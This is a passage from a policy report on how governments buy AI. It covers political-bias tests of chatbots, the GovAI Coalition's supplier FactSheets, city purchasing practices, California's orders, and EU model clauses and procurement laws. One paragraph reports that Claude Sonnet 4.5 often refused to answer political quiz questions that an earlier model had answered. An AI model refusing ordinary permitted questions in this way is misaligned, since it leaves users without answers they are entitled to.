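OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses showed signs of political bias. But that total includes responses that have nothing to do with politics, such as help with recipes and spreadsheets. If 1% of responses concerned politics, as many as one in a hundred of those could have been biased.

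Anthropic followed on 13 November with *Measuring political bias in Claude* (Anthropic, 2025), which gave each model 1,350 pairs of requests. Each pair covered the same topic from opposing sides, such as Democratic and Republican health policy. A model that wrote three detailed paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other would score low on even-handedness.

| Model | Even-handedness |
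|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% |
| Grok 4 | 96% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% |
| GPT-5 | 89% |
| Llama 4 | 66% |

The setup may have favoured Claude over GPT-5. Anthropic ran Claude with a system prompt that the company had recently updated with instructions on neutrality, and ran GPT-5 without one. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded the answers, though when Anthropic used GPT-5 as a second grader, the two models' even-handedness grades matched 92% of the time. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, the graders differed most over Llama 4 because GPT-5 sometimes passed polite answers that did not do what the user had asked.

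Neither company mentioned the executive order. OpenAI wrote that people need to trust ChatGPT to be objective, and Anthropic wrote that a biased model fails to respect users' independence. Journalists, however, made the connection. Fortune (2025) presented Anthropic's post as a response to a political fight over "woke AI", and Axios' *OpenAI says GPT-5 is its least biased model yet* (2025) noted that companies still did not know how to comply with the order. The companies' silence is weak evidence of whether the order influenced them, since a developer that gave in to political pressure would probably present the result as its own principle.

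### What the order can explain

Much of this work began before the order. Anthropic had trained Claude since early 2024 to discuss politics without taking partisan stances, and had reported bias results for each new model since February 2025. OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, already had a section headed "Assume an objective point of view", as TechRadar's *OpenAI just updated its 187-page rulebook* reported. In January 2025 OpenAI had cut the phrase "politically unbiased by default" from a policy paper, but The Express Tribune's *OpenAI updates policy, removes reference to 'politically unbiased' model* (2025) reported that the company still called objectivity a key goal.

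The order is also unlikely to have caused OpenAI's 30% improvement. OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, fifteen days after Trump signed the order, which left little time to retrain the model. But developers were already under political pressure. Conservatives had attacked Google in 2024 after Gemini generated historically inaccurate images of the Founding Fathers. The order's effect as a purchasing rule is therefore hard to separate from the effect of political pressure.

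Anthropic's scores changed little after November, when the models it tested scored 95% and 94%. *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) reports 95% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 96% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. By then, Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of the values it wants the model to have, included equal treatment of political viewpoints, and Anthropic had asked outside groups to review how its models handle free expression.

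Independent researchers looked for a shift to the right and mostly did not find one. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* describes a test that gave seven chatbots two political quizzes and compared their answers with results from 2024. The mainstream chatbots still leaned left when they answered, except xAI's Grok, which had moved right on one quiz but came out as an "establishment liberal" on the other. xAI's owner, Elon Musk, had publicly called one of Grok's answers idiotic and promised to fix it by morning, which explains the change better than a purchasing rule does.

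The one change in Claude was that Claude Sonnet 4.5, released two months after the order, often refused to answer the quiz questions, which Claude Sonnet 4 had regularly answered. In Anthropic's own test, Sonnet 4.5 refused only 3% of requests. The results are compatible because the quiz questions are about the model's own opinions, while most of Anthropic's requests are for help with a task. The refusals fit the order's idea of a neutral tool, but also the traits Anthropic had been training since 2024.

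*PoliticsBench*, a test from March 2026, also found a left-wing lean. It put eight models through role-play scenarios and scored them from −100 (most conservative) to +100 (most liberal). Seven scored between 19 and 39, including Claude at about 25. Grok averaged −8, too close to zero to count as a clear lean. A model can therefore treat Democratic and Republican requests almost equally and still lean left when it has to make its own choices.

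The order more plausibly influenced what developers publish than how their models behave. Agencies can ask for bias results and an explanation of the method, and a developer with a public, automated test can give every agency the same answer. Developers may also have influenced the rules. A month after Anthropic published its paired requests, OMB gave "testing prompt pairs" on political topics as an example of a suitable evaluation. The Energy Department then wrote such tests into its clause.

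A supplier that did need to change its model's answers for the government could often do so easily. Andrew Hall of Stanford and two co-authors found that a small change to the prompt makes many models more neutral in users' eyes, according to the Stanford Graduate School of Business. Anthropic lets companies that build on Claude set their own political defaults, within its usage policy. A developer may still prefer to offer everyone one neutral default, with or without a federal rule, because it would lose no income from data and participants in Hall's study trusted the more neutral answers more.

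### Who decides what is neutral

The administration defends the order as a customer's decision about what to buy. An agency that uses a chatbot to answer citizens is responsible for what it tells them, and taxpayers can reasonably object to paying for a tool that distorts facts to suit a cause. The order cites an image generator that changed the race or sex of popes and Vikings because its developer had put diversity ahead of accuracy. A museum or a school could not rely on such a tool, whatever its staff's politics. The order states that the government should be "hesitant to regulate" models in the private market. Trump hoped for an effect beyond federal purchasing, however, and at the signing he encouraged "all American companies" to join him, according to Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025).

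Critics object mainly to the neutrality principle. Brookings' *Trump's executive orders politicize AI* asks what freedom from "ideological dogmas such as DEI" means in practice. The order counts "unconscious bias" and "systemic racism" among DEI concepts, but scholars study both. Suppose an official asks a model whether employers treat identical CVs differently depending on the applicant's name. An accurate summary of the experiments could satisfy the first principle but seem to the official to breach the second. Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* (2025) cites studies in which models that focused on accuracy appeared biased because the facts favoured one side.

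A supplier that cannot tell which answers will be acceptable has a reason to steer its model away from anything officials might dislike. If private users share that model, they get the cautious answers too, and the government comes closer to controlling speech outside its contracts, which the First Amendment restricts. In August 2026, the privacy group EPIC (2026) and three other organisations asked GSA to drop the "ill-defined" principles from its draft clause. GSA removed the list and kept a softer requirement to make reasonable efforts to be accurate, but OMB's memo still applies to agencies.

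Merve Hickok of the Center for AI and Digital Policy thinks the government is enforcing the rules too weakly. In *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps* (Hickok, 2026), she objects that OMB relies on suppliers' own scores and does not require independent evaluation. A supplier with results like Claude's could submit a score in the mid-nineties from one test and leave out another test that found a clear lean. The Energy Department partly closes this gap by requiring tests that it defines or approves.

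Hickok also cites the administration's treatment of Grok. Her organisation and others warned OMB that Grok had repeated claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa and talking points from Holocaust deniers. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, had told senators that the repercussions for selling the government an untruthful model were "pretty harsh". By Hickok's account in March 2026, the administration had taken no action and was expanding its use of Grok. She is a party to the complaint, and lenience towards one supplier does not prove that officials would punish another for its politics, though a vague standard would allow them to do both.

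An agency could limit its discretion by naming the test and the passing score before companies bid. Suppliers might then train their models to pass the test, but they would know what the agency meant by "neutral".

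## US cities and states asking suppliers to disclose

A single city can offer an AI supplier far less business than GSA can. When San José, California, asked companies in 2023 how their products handled privacy and data, the companies hesitated to answer. Other governments told the city's privacy staff they had the same problem, and the staff proposed working together. About 50 agencies attended the first meeting that November, according to *Government AI Coalition*, the GovAI Coalition's page on the city's website. By August 2025 the coalition included more than 850 public agencies.

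In March 2024 the coalition published its best-known tool, the AI FactSheet, a form with 23 open-ended questions for suppliers. Suppliers complete it voluntarily unless an agency requires it for a purchase. Most suppliers that have completed it explain what their product is for but reveal little about how they trained or tested it.

### One form for many buyers

*The Power of the Collective Purse* (Sharma and Adler, 2024) compares the coalition to a union bargaining collectively. State and local governments spent about $1.3 trillion on procurement in 2019, against $586 billion for the federal government, but they spend it separately. If hundreds of them ask the same questions, a supplier has more to lose by refusing. It also has less work, because it can answer once and put the form in a shared registry. Sharma and Adler report that members struggled to get FactSheets when they asked alone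 and had more success as a group.

The spending figures overstate the coalition's buying power because they cover every kind of purchase by every state and local government. Members share a form but do not pool their orders. Each agency decides whether to require answers, so a supplier that refuses to answer one city can still sell to another. Sharma and Adler acknowledge that nobody has fully tested whether the coalition can match the bargaining power of the largest technology companies.

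The GovAI Coalition's *FactSheet for AI Systems* covers the three business-model commitments unevenly. It asks whether a customer can stay on the current model when the supplier updates it. It also asks whether anyone has studied the system's bias or accuracy, and whether the agency may read the study. It asks how the supplier trained the system and whether the supplier had the right to use the training material, but it doesn't directly ask about training on the agency's own documents. A supplier can also answer truthfully without promising anything, for example by stating that it replaces the model whenever it chooses.

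The coalition wrote standard contract terms to make suppliers' answers binding. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2024), a policy think tank, the terms require a supplier to keep its FactSheet accurate, explain how the system produces its outputs and demonstrate that it manages bias. They bind a supplier only if an agency includes them in its contract, in which case a false answer on the form could be a breach.

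### What suppliers disclosed

In *Disclosure or Marketing?* (2026), Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues, most of them at Carnegie Mellon University, examined 39 completed FactSheets that suppliers had submitted by October 2025. Two team members scored the answers independently and then settled their disagreements. They used a rubric from the non-profit Center for Democracy & Technology, which gives 1 for little or no relevant information, 2 for partial information and 3 for specific detail. The team also interviewed nine people from suppliers and ten from public agencies.

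Suppliers did best at describing the intended use and limits of their products, where 16 of the 39 forms earned the top score. Many clearly stated a tool's purpose, such as processing building permits. On training data, 22 forms received the lowest score, ten the middle score and seven the top score. None earned the top score for testing. Twenty-one gave no performance results, and 18 of those mentioned a measure such as accuracy but included no numbers. Answers about how companies governed their AI were also thin, and some were just a blank field or a broken link.

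The following answers show what earned each score.

| Score | Training data | Testing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Datasets "collected with proprietary methods" | "High accuracy" in internal tests and customer feedback |
| 2 | Web pages that government customers had already published | 79.5% precision against a target of 90%, with no account of the method |
| 3 | A random sample of text from free accounts, with identifying details removed | No supplier |

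The answer in the bottom row came from a company that sells a writing tool and trains on text from people with free, non-business accounts. It earned full marks for clearly explaining this form of data monetisation. The scores measure how much a supplier reveals, so a supplier can score well while doing what a public buyer would like it to stop doing. A city can still use the answer to warn staff not to paste public records into the free version.

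The test results that suppliers did report are hard to compare because none of the tests used a public dataset. One supplier claimed its chatbot had "90% response accuracy based on internal testing". If a second chatbot also scored 90%, a city could not tell whether one company had asked about library opening hours and the other about disputed benefit claims.

These suppliers had chosen to take part in a disclosure scheme, so other suppliers may well disclose less. The scoring involved judgement because the rubric was not designed for a form with many separate questions, and other researchers might have scored some answers a point higher or lower. But a FactSheet with no test results would score poorly under almost any rubric.

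### Why suppliers held back

Many suppliers treated the FactSheet as an advertisement. The coalition makes completed forms searchable, so a form may be the first thing a potential customer reads about a product. One supplier told Kuehnert and colleagues that it wanted to "maximize the eyeballs". Another gave its product's performance as a "70 to 90 percent reduction in report-writing time". The figure covers possible savings but not errors in the reports. Some officials wanted little more than this. A finance specialist for one city cared only about how a product solved the problem, not how it worked.

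The same publicity made suppliers cautious about technical detail, because they expected public-records laws to expose whatever they wrote to an agency. One supplier said "Everything's FOIAed," referring to freedom-of-information requests, and warned that the answers could reach competitors. Another would not describe its methods because "that's our edge". Small companies without legal staff worried most about these risks.

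Competition better explains why suppliers withhold their methods than why they withhold their results, because a supplier can publish its error rate without revealing how it built the product. But when disclosure is voluntary, a supplier that publishes its errors may lose sales because it can look worse than rivals that publish nothing.

Other suppliers did not know the answers. Many build their products on a large developer's model and have never seen its training data, like the small reseller under GSA's clause. Some suggested that the form should let them select a common model from a list, since "everyone is using GPT". All nine interviewees from suppliers worked for companies with 200 people or fewer. At least in this sample, the questions about how a model was made went to companies with little power over its developer.

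Kuehnert and colleagues still think the FactSheet is worth keeping as a way to start a conversation. It gives both sides a shared vocabulary and helps the buyer see what to ask next. One supplier wrote that it managed bias through "a mandatory human review process". An official could ask who reviews the cases, how many they see and how often they overrule the system. A privacy specialist at another agency said that a supplier had given an honest but imperfect answer because it "felt safe in the relationship" and did not expect a trap.

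These accounts come from people already active in the coalition, and the study did not measure how often follow-up questions produced the missing information. It recommends that cities not rely on the form for a technical evaluation and that the coalition not award a quality certificate based only on suppliers' answers.

### Purchases that never reach the form

Cities acquire much of their AI without a FactSheet, a competition or a negotiated contract. For *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI* (2024), Johnson, Silva and colleagues interviewed 19 employees of seven US cities between December 2023 and June 2024 and found that cities most often acquired AI without a formal tender.

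- Staff can buy cheap tools with a government purchasing card if the price is below a set limit. One city's generative AI pilot cost $5.
- Staff can sign up for free tools, and companies, foundations and universities donate others.
- A city can "piggyback" on a contract that another government has already negotiated, usually without reopening its terms.
- A supplier can add AI features to software that a city already uses.

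The price of an AI tool is often a poor guide to its risk, but cities set their price limits on the assumption that expensive purchases are the risky ones. In one city, an employee used a free transcription tool that collected data without proper consent. The supplier could have used recordings of residents or confidential meetings to improve its models. Because the tool was free, the city had no tender or contract through which to ask about data use or prohibit it. The employee accepted the supplier's online terms by signing up.

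Even when cities did ask, suppliers often refused. Interviewees described companies that cited intellectual property to avoid completing FactSheets, would not say whether they would train on city data, or would not let a city opt out of such training. Some cities dropped the supplier, including one that stopped paying for Zoom because it was uncomfortable with the AI notetaker, but others depended too heavily on the software to do so.

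The power to refuse a purchase seems to have mattered more than the wording of the questions. In a city that required an AI review before any purchase, the IT director asked a supplier for basic performance figures. The supplier said they were proprietary, which was not an acceptable answer under city policy, so the director rejected the product. In other cities the reviewers could only advise, and purchases went ahead after suppliers had failed to meet the city's standards. Three of the seven cities had set up AI reviews before purchase, which can also cover free and cheap tools.

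The interviews ended about three months after the coalition published its form, so they cover only the form's first few months. The sample also leans towards large cities, which probably have more staff to spare for this work than most local governments.

A later analysis of state contracts suggests that formal purchasing does not guarantee much disclosure either. The Federation of American Scientists' *How State Should Purchase AI to Ensure Accountable Use* (2026) covers more than 1,000 AI contracts in California, Florida and Utah. It classed 77% of their provisions as boilerplate, 5.3% as dealing with transparency and 2.4% as dealing with fairness and accountability. Counting provisions is a crude measure, since one strong audit clause can matter more than ten vague ones. But some of the contracts last a decade or more, so a state that leaves out a term may wait years for another chance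 to add it.

Piggybacking can spread good terms as well as bad ones. If the first government negotiates a ban on training with its data, every city that adopts the contract can get the same protection, even if it has no bargaining power. The coalition's members had shared more than 100 cooperative contracts by August 2025.

### California's two orders

California has more purchasing power than any city in the coalition, and its governor, Gavin Newsom, tried to use it. The State of California's *Executive Order N-5-26* (2026), signed on 30 March, directed two state departments to recommend new certifications for companies that want state contracts. A company would "attest to and explain" its safeguards against illegal content, harmful bias and civil rights violations. The list of subjects is open-ended, but it does not mention data monetisation, audit access or stable policies. The provision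 closest to data monetisation is a separate instruction to publish a toolkit, including contract terms, for limiting the data that agencies collect.

The departments had 120 days to make recommendations, until 28 July according to Baker Botts' *California Publishes Executive Order on AI*. The recommendations would not bind anyone, since the order says only that certifications "may be" added to state contracting. Akin Gump's *Executive Order N-5-26* (2026), a law firm's analysis, notes that the order lacks the force of law and does not direct agencies to re-evaluate existing contracts. The California Governor's Office's *As Trump rolls back protections, Governor Newsom signs first-of-its-kind executive order* (2026) says the aim is to "explore" stronger standards. The state does not appear to have published the recommendations or introduced any of the certifications.

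The order also asked for reforms to ensure that the state does not contract with companies that a court has found to have unlawfully undermined privacy or civil liberties. A developer could then lose state business for how it had treated its private customers. Such a ban would resemble the one the Supreme Court struck down in *Gould*, and would be most vulnerable to legal challenge where the developer had broken a law that Congress reserves for federal enforcement.

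The order also addresses federal pressure on suppliers, though it does not name Anthropic. The state's information security chief must review any new federal designation of a company as a supply-chain risk. If the designation seems improper, state departments will get guidance on how to keep buying from that company. A developer designated after a dispute with the Pentagon over its usage policy could therefore still sell to California.

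In September 2026, California governor Gavin Newsom signed laws that create a state registry of AI auditors and a framework for independent organisations to assess AI models, according to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026). A week later, the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) gave a state agency until 1 May 2027 to publish the criteria these organisations must meet. It also required the agency to advise the governor by 16 November 2026 on stricter rules for the largest developers, such as placing auditors inside their laboratories and requiring independent checks of the safety reports they must already file under state law.

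These measures regulate developers rather than set conditions of sale, so they do not depend on how much California buys. They also apply to the companies that train the models, and the small suppliers in the FactSheet study could not get answers from those companies. If the new organisations begin work in 2027, a city could ask a supplier for one of their reports instead of the supplier's own description.

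### Compulsory answers and outside tests

The Federation of American Scientists wants states to make fact sheets a condition of winning and renewing an AI contract. Every bidder would then have to answer, so suppliers would no longer gain an advantage by staying silent. But they could still give uninformative answers such as "proprietary methods," which an agency that only checks for blank fields would accept. The coalition reviews FactSheets mainly for completeness.

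Compulsory questions would work better if they had short answers that a buyer could check. An agency might ask, "Does your company, or any company whose model you use, train on customers' inputs?" and require a yes or no with the relevant contract clause attached. A small supplier could answer from the developer's terms without seeing the training data. If the agency also made the answer part of the contract, it would have a remedy for a false one.

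Requiring disclosure does not guarantee full disclosure. California requires state agencies to declare their high-risk automated systems every year. The journalist Khari Johnson (2026), in *California admits using high-risk AI*, found that agencies declared none one year and six the next, including systems they should have declared earlier. Suppliers have more to lose from disclosure than agencies do, so they would have at least as much reason to interpret questions narrowly.

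An outside test would give buyers results that the supplier had not selected. It would also help the many cities that do not know what a good answer looks like, a problem that better answers from suppliers cannot solve. A privacy specialist told Johnson and colleagues that her department asked suppliers for performance statistics but could not judge whether the numbers were acceptable. If an independent laboratory tested every bidder's product on the same questions, the city could at least rank the products.

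Few cities could pay for such testing alone. If a test cost $100,000, one city could not justify it for a $50,000 contract, but 200 coalition members could split the cost at $500 each. Members would still need some local checks, because a permit-reading tool that works on one city's forms may fail on another's. Like GSA's automated tests, a shared test would not show what the supplier does with a city's data.

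Published test results would also be available to private customers, as public FactSheets are now. A hospital or small business considering the same product could read them for free. Sharma and Adler expect a larger spillover, in which companies outside the coalition adopt its standards to stay competitive. Neither Kuehnert and colleagues nor Johnson and colleagues report a supplier that changed how it treats its other customers in response to a city's request.

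## The European Union's model clauses and proposed procurement laws

European public buyers have had model contract terms for AI since September 2023, whereas American cities had to write their own questions for suppliers. The terms are voluntary and mainly protect the buyer that uses them. In 2026 the European Commission proposed two laws that would bind public buyers. The Public Procurement Act would change how they score bids, and the Cloud and AI Development Act would generally limit them to officially recognised cloud services, including AI that runs in the cloud. The proposed requirements mostly concern where a supplier is established and who controls it, and few concern how it earns money.

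### Clauses a buyer can copy

The model clauses come from the Community of Practice on the Procurement of AI, a network of public buyers that the European Commission supports. It published them on 29 September 2023, while the EU was negotiating its AI Act, and later revised them to match the final law, according to the Commission's *Updated EU AI model contractual clauses*. The Commission describes the text as a working document that does not reflect its official position, and buyers use it at their own risk.

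The high-risk version is for systems that the AI Act classifies as high-risk, such as software that helps decide who receives welfare benefits. The light version is for other AI, and buyers can adapt it. Both attach to an ordinary contract, which must still cover price, liability and delivery.

Article 15 of the European Commission's *Model contractual clauses for the public procurement of High-Risk AI* (2025) bars the supplier from using the buyer's data sets "for any purpose other than the performance of the Agreement". The supplier therefore cannot monetise the data unless the buyer grants an exception in an annex. The supplier must also destroy the data when the buyer asks, and provide evidence of this on demand.

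The definition of data sets suits a custom-built system better than a chatbot, because it refers to data "used in the development of the AI System". It plainly covers case files that a city hands over to train a fraud detector, but it may not cover the questions that staff type into a finished chatbot. A buyer can remove the doubt by listing prompts, uploaded files and outputs in the annex.

Under Article 20, the buyer may audit the supplier once a year or after a substantial modification of the system. The supplier must provide information, make staff available for interviews and open its premises. The buyer can bring in an independent auditor at its own expense and publish the conclusions. It normally compensates the supplier for its costs, unless the audit finds a breach. GSA's automated tests cover only how a model behaves, whereas an auditor with these powers could also check what the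 supplier does with the buyer's files.

Article 4 requires technical documentation that would let the buyer or a third party check compliance. The supplier must explain where its training data came from, which outside models it built on and how it tested the system, and must include signed and dated test reports. Many companies would have to disclose far more than they do now, since none of the American suppliers that completed FactSheets earned the top score for testing.

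A small company that builds on a large developer's model might be unable to comply with the model clauses. A drafting note to Article 3 assumes that the supplier or its subcontractors have full access to the training data, which such a company rarely has. Article 17 lets the buyer demand a copy of that data unless the annex rules this out. Few large developers would agree to provide it, so a chatbot buyer would probably have to give up this right.

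Article 2, on risk management, requires the supplier to identify risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, test the system against measures set in advance, and keep the assessment up to date throughout the contract. But the remaining risk only has to be "judged to be acceptable by the Supplier", so a buyer with a lower tolerance has to write its own limit.

The clauses do least to secure stable policies. They define a substantial modification as an unplanned change after delivery that affects the system's compliance or its intended purpose. After such a change, the supplier must update the documentation and repeat its own conformity assessment. The clauses don't require it to warn the buyer beforehand, keep the old version running or hold the price. If a developer replaced the model behind a city's chatbot overnight and the new model still complied, the change might not count as substantial.

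The light version leaves out several of these protections. According to Wall's *EU model contractual clauses for AI procurement*, only the high-risk version requires a quality management system, a conformity assessment and detailed audits.

| Commitment | High-risk version | Light version |
|---|---|---|
| No data monetisation | Buyer's data sets used only for the contract, unless the annex allows more | A framework for deciding rights over data sets |
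| Audit access | Yearly audit with interviews and site visits | Basic compliance monitoring |
| Stable policies | New documents and checks after a substantial modification | Continuing risk management, but no conformity assessment |

The clauses are contractual commitments, but much of the high-risk version repeats the AI Act, which requires providers of high-risk systems to manage risks, keep technical documentation and logs, and allow for human oversight. Those duties protect private customers as well as public ones. Most were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed a delay, until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as welfare decisions. A contract can impose the duties before they take legal effect, and the buyer can enforce them without waiting for a regulator. The articles on data and audits go further beyond the act, which does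 not generally stop developers from training on customers' data or give customers a right to inspect developers.

There appears to be no public count of contracts that use the clauses. Wall describes them as "rapidly becoming" a source of good practice for private contracts, but gives no figures and names no company that has adopted them. He also thinks even the light version is more than many purchases need.

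### Who fills in the blanks

Albert Sanchez-Graells, who urged restraint in using procurement for other policy goals, also argues in *No meaningful progress on EU model clauses for AI procurement* that the model clauses leave buyers to write the rules that matter. Article 8 requires "an appropriate level of accuracy" and refers to an annex for the details, but that annex contains only the instruction "Describe here the required levels of accuracy." The annex on security gives little more detail.

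Sanchez-Graells expects buyers to fill these gaps by citing a technical standard, negotiating with the supplier or asking each bidder to propose its own terms. In all three cases the buyer accepts rules that somebody else wrote. Only a few large and skilled public bodies could complete the annexes well, and they could have managed without the clauses. Other buyers may assume that attaching the clauses has solved the problem. He found that the commentary that came with the 2025 revision added little beyond cross-references to the AI Act.

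The Commission does not seem to have replied to Sanchez-Graells directly. When it released the clauses in 2023, it warned that they "need to be customized to each specific contractual context". That is a reasonable defence of the empty accuracy annex, because no single error rate would suit every use. A rate of 5% might be acceptable in a tool that sorts incoming letters, since a clerk can redirect missorted ones, but it would produce 5,000 wrong results in a system that screens 100,000 benefit claims. The Commission could still have supplied sample figures for common uses, and Sanchez-Graells suggests a library of such options. He also proposes that an independent authority approve public purchases of AI.

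His criticism applies less to data and audits. A buyer that leaves the high-risk annexes blank is still protected by a ban on reusing its data and can still send in auditors. The greater danger is that the buyer picks the wrong version. In 2023, Sanchez-Graells expected most purchases to use the light version, which has no default audit clause. A buyer that had never read the high-risk version might not notice the omission.

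Model clauses do not give a buyer bargaining power. A small town can attach the full set to its tender, but a large developer can decline to bid and wait for the town to accept the developer's standard terms.

### The Public Procurement Act

The European Commission's *Proposal for a regulation on public contracts and concessions* (2026), usually called the Public Procurement Act, appeared on 9 September. It is a single regulation that would apply directly in every member state and replace the three procurement directives of 2014, including the one that requires criteria to be linked to the contract's subject matter.

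Under the proposal, quality would normally count for at least 30% of a bid's score, or 50% for labour-intensive contracts, according to The Next Web's *EU proposes a single procurement rulebook with a European preference*. A buyer could give quality less weight only if its specifications or performance clauses already ensured quality, according to Loyens & Loeff's *From three Directives to one Regulation*. Quality would include environmental and social factors, innovation, security, resilience and European preference.

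A buyer could score data protection or audit access as part of quality, but it would not have to. In its *Questions and answers on the EU Public Procurement Act*, the European Commission promises buyers "ample flexibility and discretion" over the criteria. A city might give 15 of its 30 quality points to a ban on training with its data, or it might give all 30 to response times. The rule would still help somewhat, because a buyer that now chooses on price alone would need something else to score, and a supplier can show that it has made a data promise by signing the clause.

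The planned freedom to negotiate may matter more for unusual terms. Clifford Chance's *EU Public Procurement Reform* (2026), written in July about an earlier draft, describes a procedure with several rounds of negotiation, in which the buyer can drop bidders after each round using the award criteria. A ministry could ask for audit access in the first round, see which developers refuse, and adjust its demand before final offers.

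The leaked draft would have loosened the link to the subject matter without removing it. Jones Day's *Commission Proposes EU Public Procurement Act*, which discusses the September proposal, advises companies to support their environmental and social claims with "reliable, contract-specific evidence". This suggests that general promises about a company will still count for little.

European preference is the larger change. Jones Day reports that the new rules could allow buyers to restrict who takes part, require products of a certain origin or favour European content, within the limits of the EU's trade agreements. Public bodies have tended to avoid such criteria for fear of legal challenges, according to Il Sole 24 Ore's *Single Market*. The proposal would therefore reduce a ministry's legal risk in considering where a supplier comes from, but it would not clearly allow the ministry to ask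 whether the supplier trains on its other customers' data.

CCIA Europe, the European arm of the technology trade association that supported Anthropic in court, objects to preferences based on "a supplier's passport or market position". In a statement (Peters, 2026, *Public Procurement Act*), it warns of less choice, higher costs and gaps in the EU's commitments to its trading partners. The association represents companies that such rules could exclude, so it has an interest in opposing them. But a preference for European suppliers could still lead a buyer to pass over the bidder with the best terms on data or audits.

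The Free Software Foundation Europe (FSFE), which campaigns for everyone's rights to use, study, share and improve software, wants the law to measure control over the software instead. The FSFE's *Public Procurement Act* (2026) argues, "Choosing a European supplier alone does not guarantee control." A ministry can become as dependent on a closed French product as on a closed American one. The proposed law recognises free software only as a way to pursue innovation, while the FSFE wants those rights to guide every software purchase. They would let a ministry run an AI model on its own servers and keep the same version for as long as it liked, so it would depend much less on the supplier's promises about data and stability.

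The European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, now have to negotiate the text. Either could change the rules on quality or European preference before the act becomes law.

### Four levels of cloud sovereignty

The Commission had proposed the Cloud and AI Development Act three months earlier, on 3 June, to make Europe less dependent on foreign cloud companies. The European Commission's *Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026) states that three non-EU companies control over 70% of the European cloud market, and that European providers' share fell from 29% in 2017 to 15% in 2022. The act would cover much of the AI that governments buy, because its definition of cloud services includes AI systems that a supplier hosts and operates remotely, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *European Commission Publishes Proposal for Act to Reduce Reliance on Foreign Cloud* (2026).

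Cloud suppliers to the public sector would need official recognition at one of four "Union assurance levels". The European Commission's *Annexes to the Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026) set out the criteria, which become stricter at each level.

| Level | Who may qualify | Main conditions | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Any provider established in the EU | Data and infrastructure stay in the EU unless the buyer asks otherwise | Self-assessment |
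| 2 | Foreign-controlled providers with safeguards | Staff and support in the EU; protection from foreign access and disruption | Independent audit |
| 3 | EU-controlled providers, or those from approved countries | Staff are EU citizens | Independent audit |
| 4 | EU-controlled providers only | No foreign control over the software; highest security certificate | Independent audit |

Each member state would have a year from the act's entry into force to identify public activities that help preserve public order, in fields such as health, energy, policing and defence. It would then decide whether each activity needed level 2, 3 or 4. For those activities, public bodies could buy only recognised services at the required level. They would have to use level 1 services for everything else. If an assessment showed that an office needed a different service, it would have at most 12 months to switch.

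A buyer could depart from these rules if no recognised service met its needs, if a similar tender in the past year had attracted no suitable bids, or if compliance would cost too much. Because the European share of the market is so small, buyers that need level 3 or 4 might often use these exceptions.

Public buyers would also have to score bids for AI systems and innovative cloud services on "Union added value", meaning how much the bidder contributes to a European cloud and AI industry. The criterion would have to be "ancillary and not decisive". Inside Global Tech's *The EU Cloud and AI Development Act in Depth* (2026) notes that the proposal's recitals suggest a maximum of 15 points out of 120.

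Even that weight could decide a close contest. Suppose price is worth 60 points, and each bidder's price score is 60 times the lowest price divided by that bidder's price. An American company bids €100,000 and earns all 60 points. A European company bids €125,000 and earns 48. If the European company earned 12 more points for added value and the bids were otherwise equal, the two would tie, so the European company could charge almost 25% more and still win.

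The added-value criterion must also be linked to the subject matter of the contract. That link can be hard to establish, because a bidder's contribution to European industry resembles the general corporate conduct that existing case law keeps out of tenders. A buyer could safely award points for European software used in the service it is buying, but points for research the bidder does elsewhere in Europe would be easier to challenge.

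The Commission could also buy cloud and AI services for national authorities after signing an agreement with at least two member states. Joint buying would bring European governments closer to GSA's position under OneGov.

The act is at an early stage. The European Parliament's *Cloud and AI Development Act* lists it under the ordinary legislative procedure, in which Parliament and the Council have equal say. Inside Global Tech expects the assurance levels to be one of the main political disputes. Most rules would apply a year after the act entered into force, and the Commission's budget plan assumes a start-up period from 2028 to 2030.

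### Whether sovereignty changes the business model

The act restricts data monetisation. At levels 2 to 4, nobody may use data generated by the service to train an AI system that a foreign state or foreign-based company operates. The restriction depends on who runs the AI system, so it does not expressly stop a European developer from training its own models on the same data.

*The Cloud and AI Development Act Proposal* (Irion and Warso, 2026), a report for the policy group Open Future, identifies this gap. It also criticizes the restriction for covering data generated by using the service but not explicitly covering all customer data, such as files a ministry uploads. The report recommends a ban on training *any* AI system with customer data unless the public body explicitly agrees, which would apply equally to French and American developers.

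The annex on audit evidence partly fills the gap. Its list of evidence includes contract clauses under which the supplier uses data only to deliver the service, "and not for service improvements" or other secondary purposes. A supplier that signed such a clause could hardly monetise the data, wherever it came from. But the list is only indicative, so a European supplier could argue that it met the criterion itself without the clause.

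Level 1 has no restriction on AI training. Irion puts about 70% of public-sector activities at that level, so for most government work the act would leave AI training to ordinary contracts and privacy law. A town that used a level 1 chatbot would still need a clause like Article 15 of the model contract to restrict training.

The act does more for audit access. To reach level 2 or above, a supplier would have to pay for an independent audit, give the auditors access to its data and premises, and undergo a review every year. The Commission would list recognised services in a public register, which private companies could consult for free, and any revocation would stay visible there for five years. Each buyer has to arrange its own audit under the model clauses, but under the act a single audit would serve every public buyer in Europe. The audits would cover security, location, control and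 some uses of data, but not the accuracy of a chatbot's answers.

Level 2 protects the buyer from a foreign government or parent company that tries to cut off or degrade the service, but it does not stop a European-owned supplier from retiring a model, rewriting its usage policy or doubling its price.

A hypothetical American-owned developer that trains on no customer's data, opens its systems to auditors and gives a year's notice of any change could never reach level 4, whatever it promised. A hypothetical European-owned developer that trains on its customers' data inside the EU and changes its terms at will could reach that level if it met the security, staffing and software criteria and the auditor did not insist on the clause about secondary purposes.

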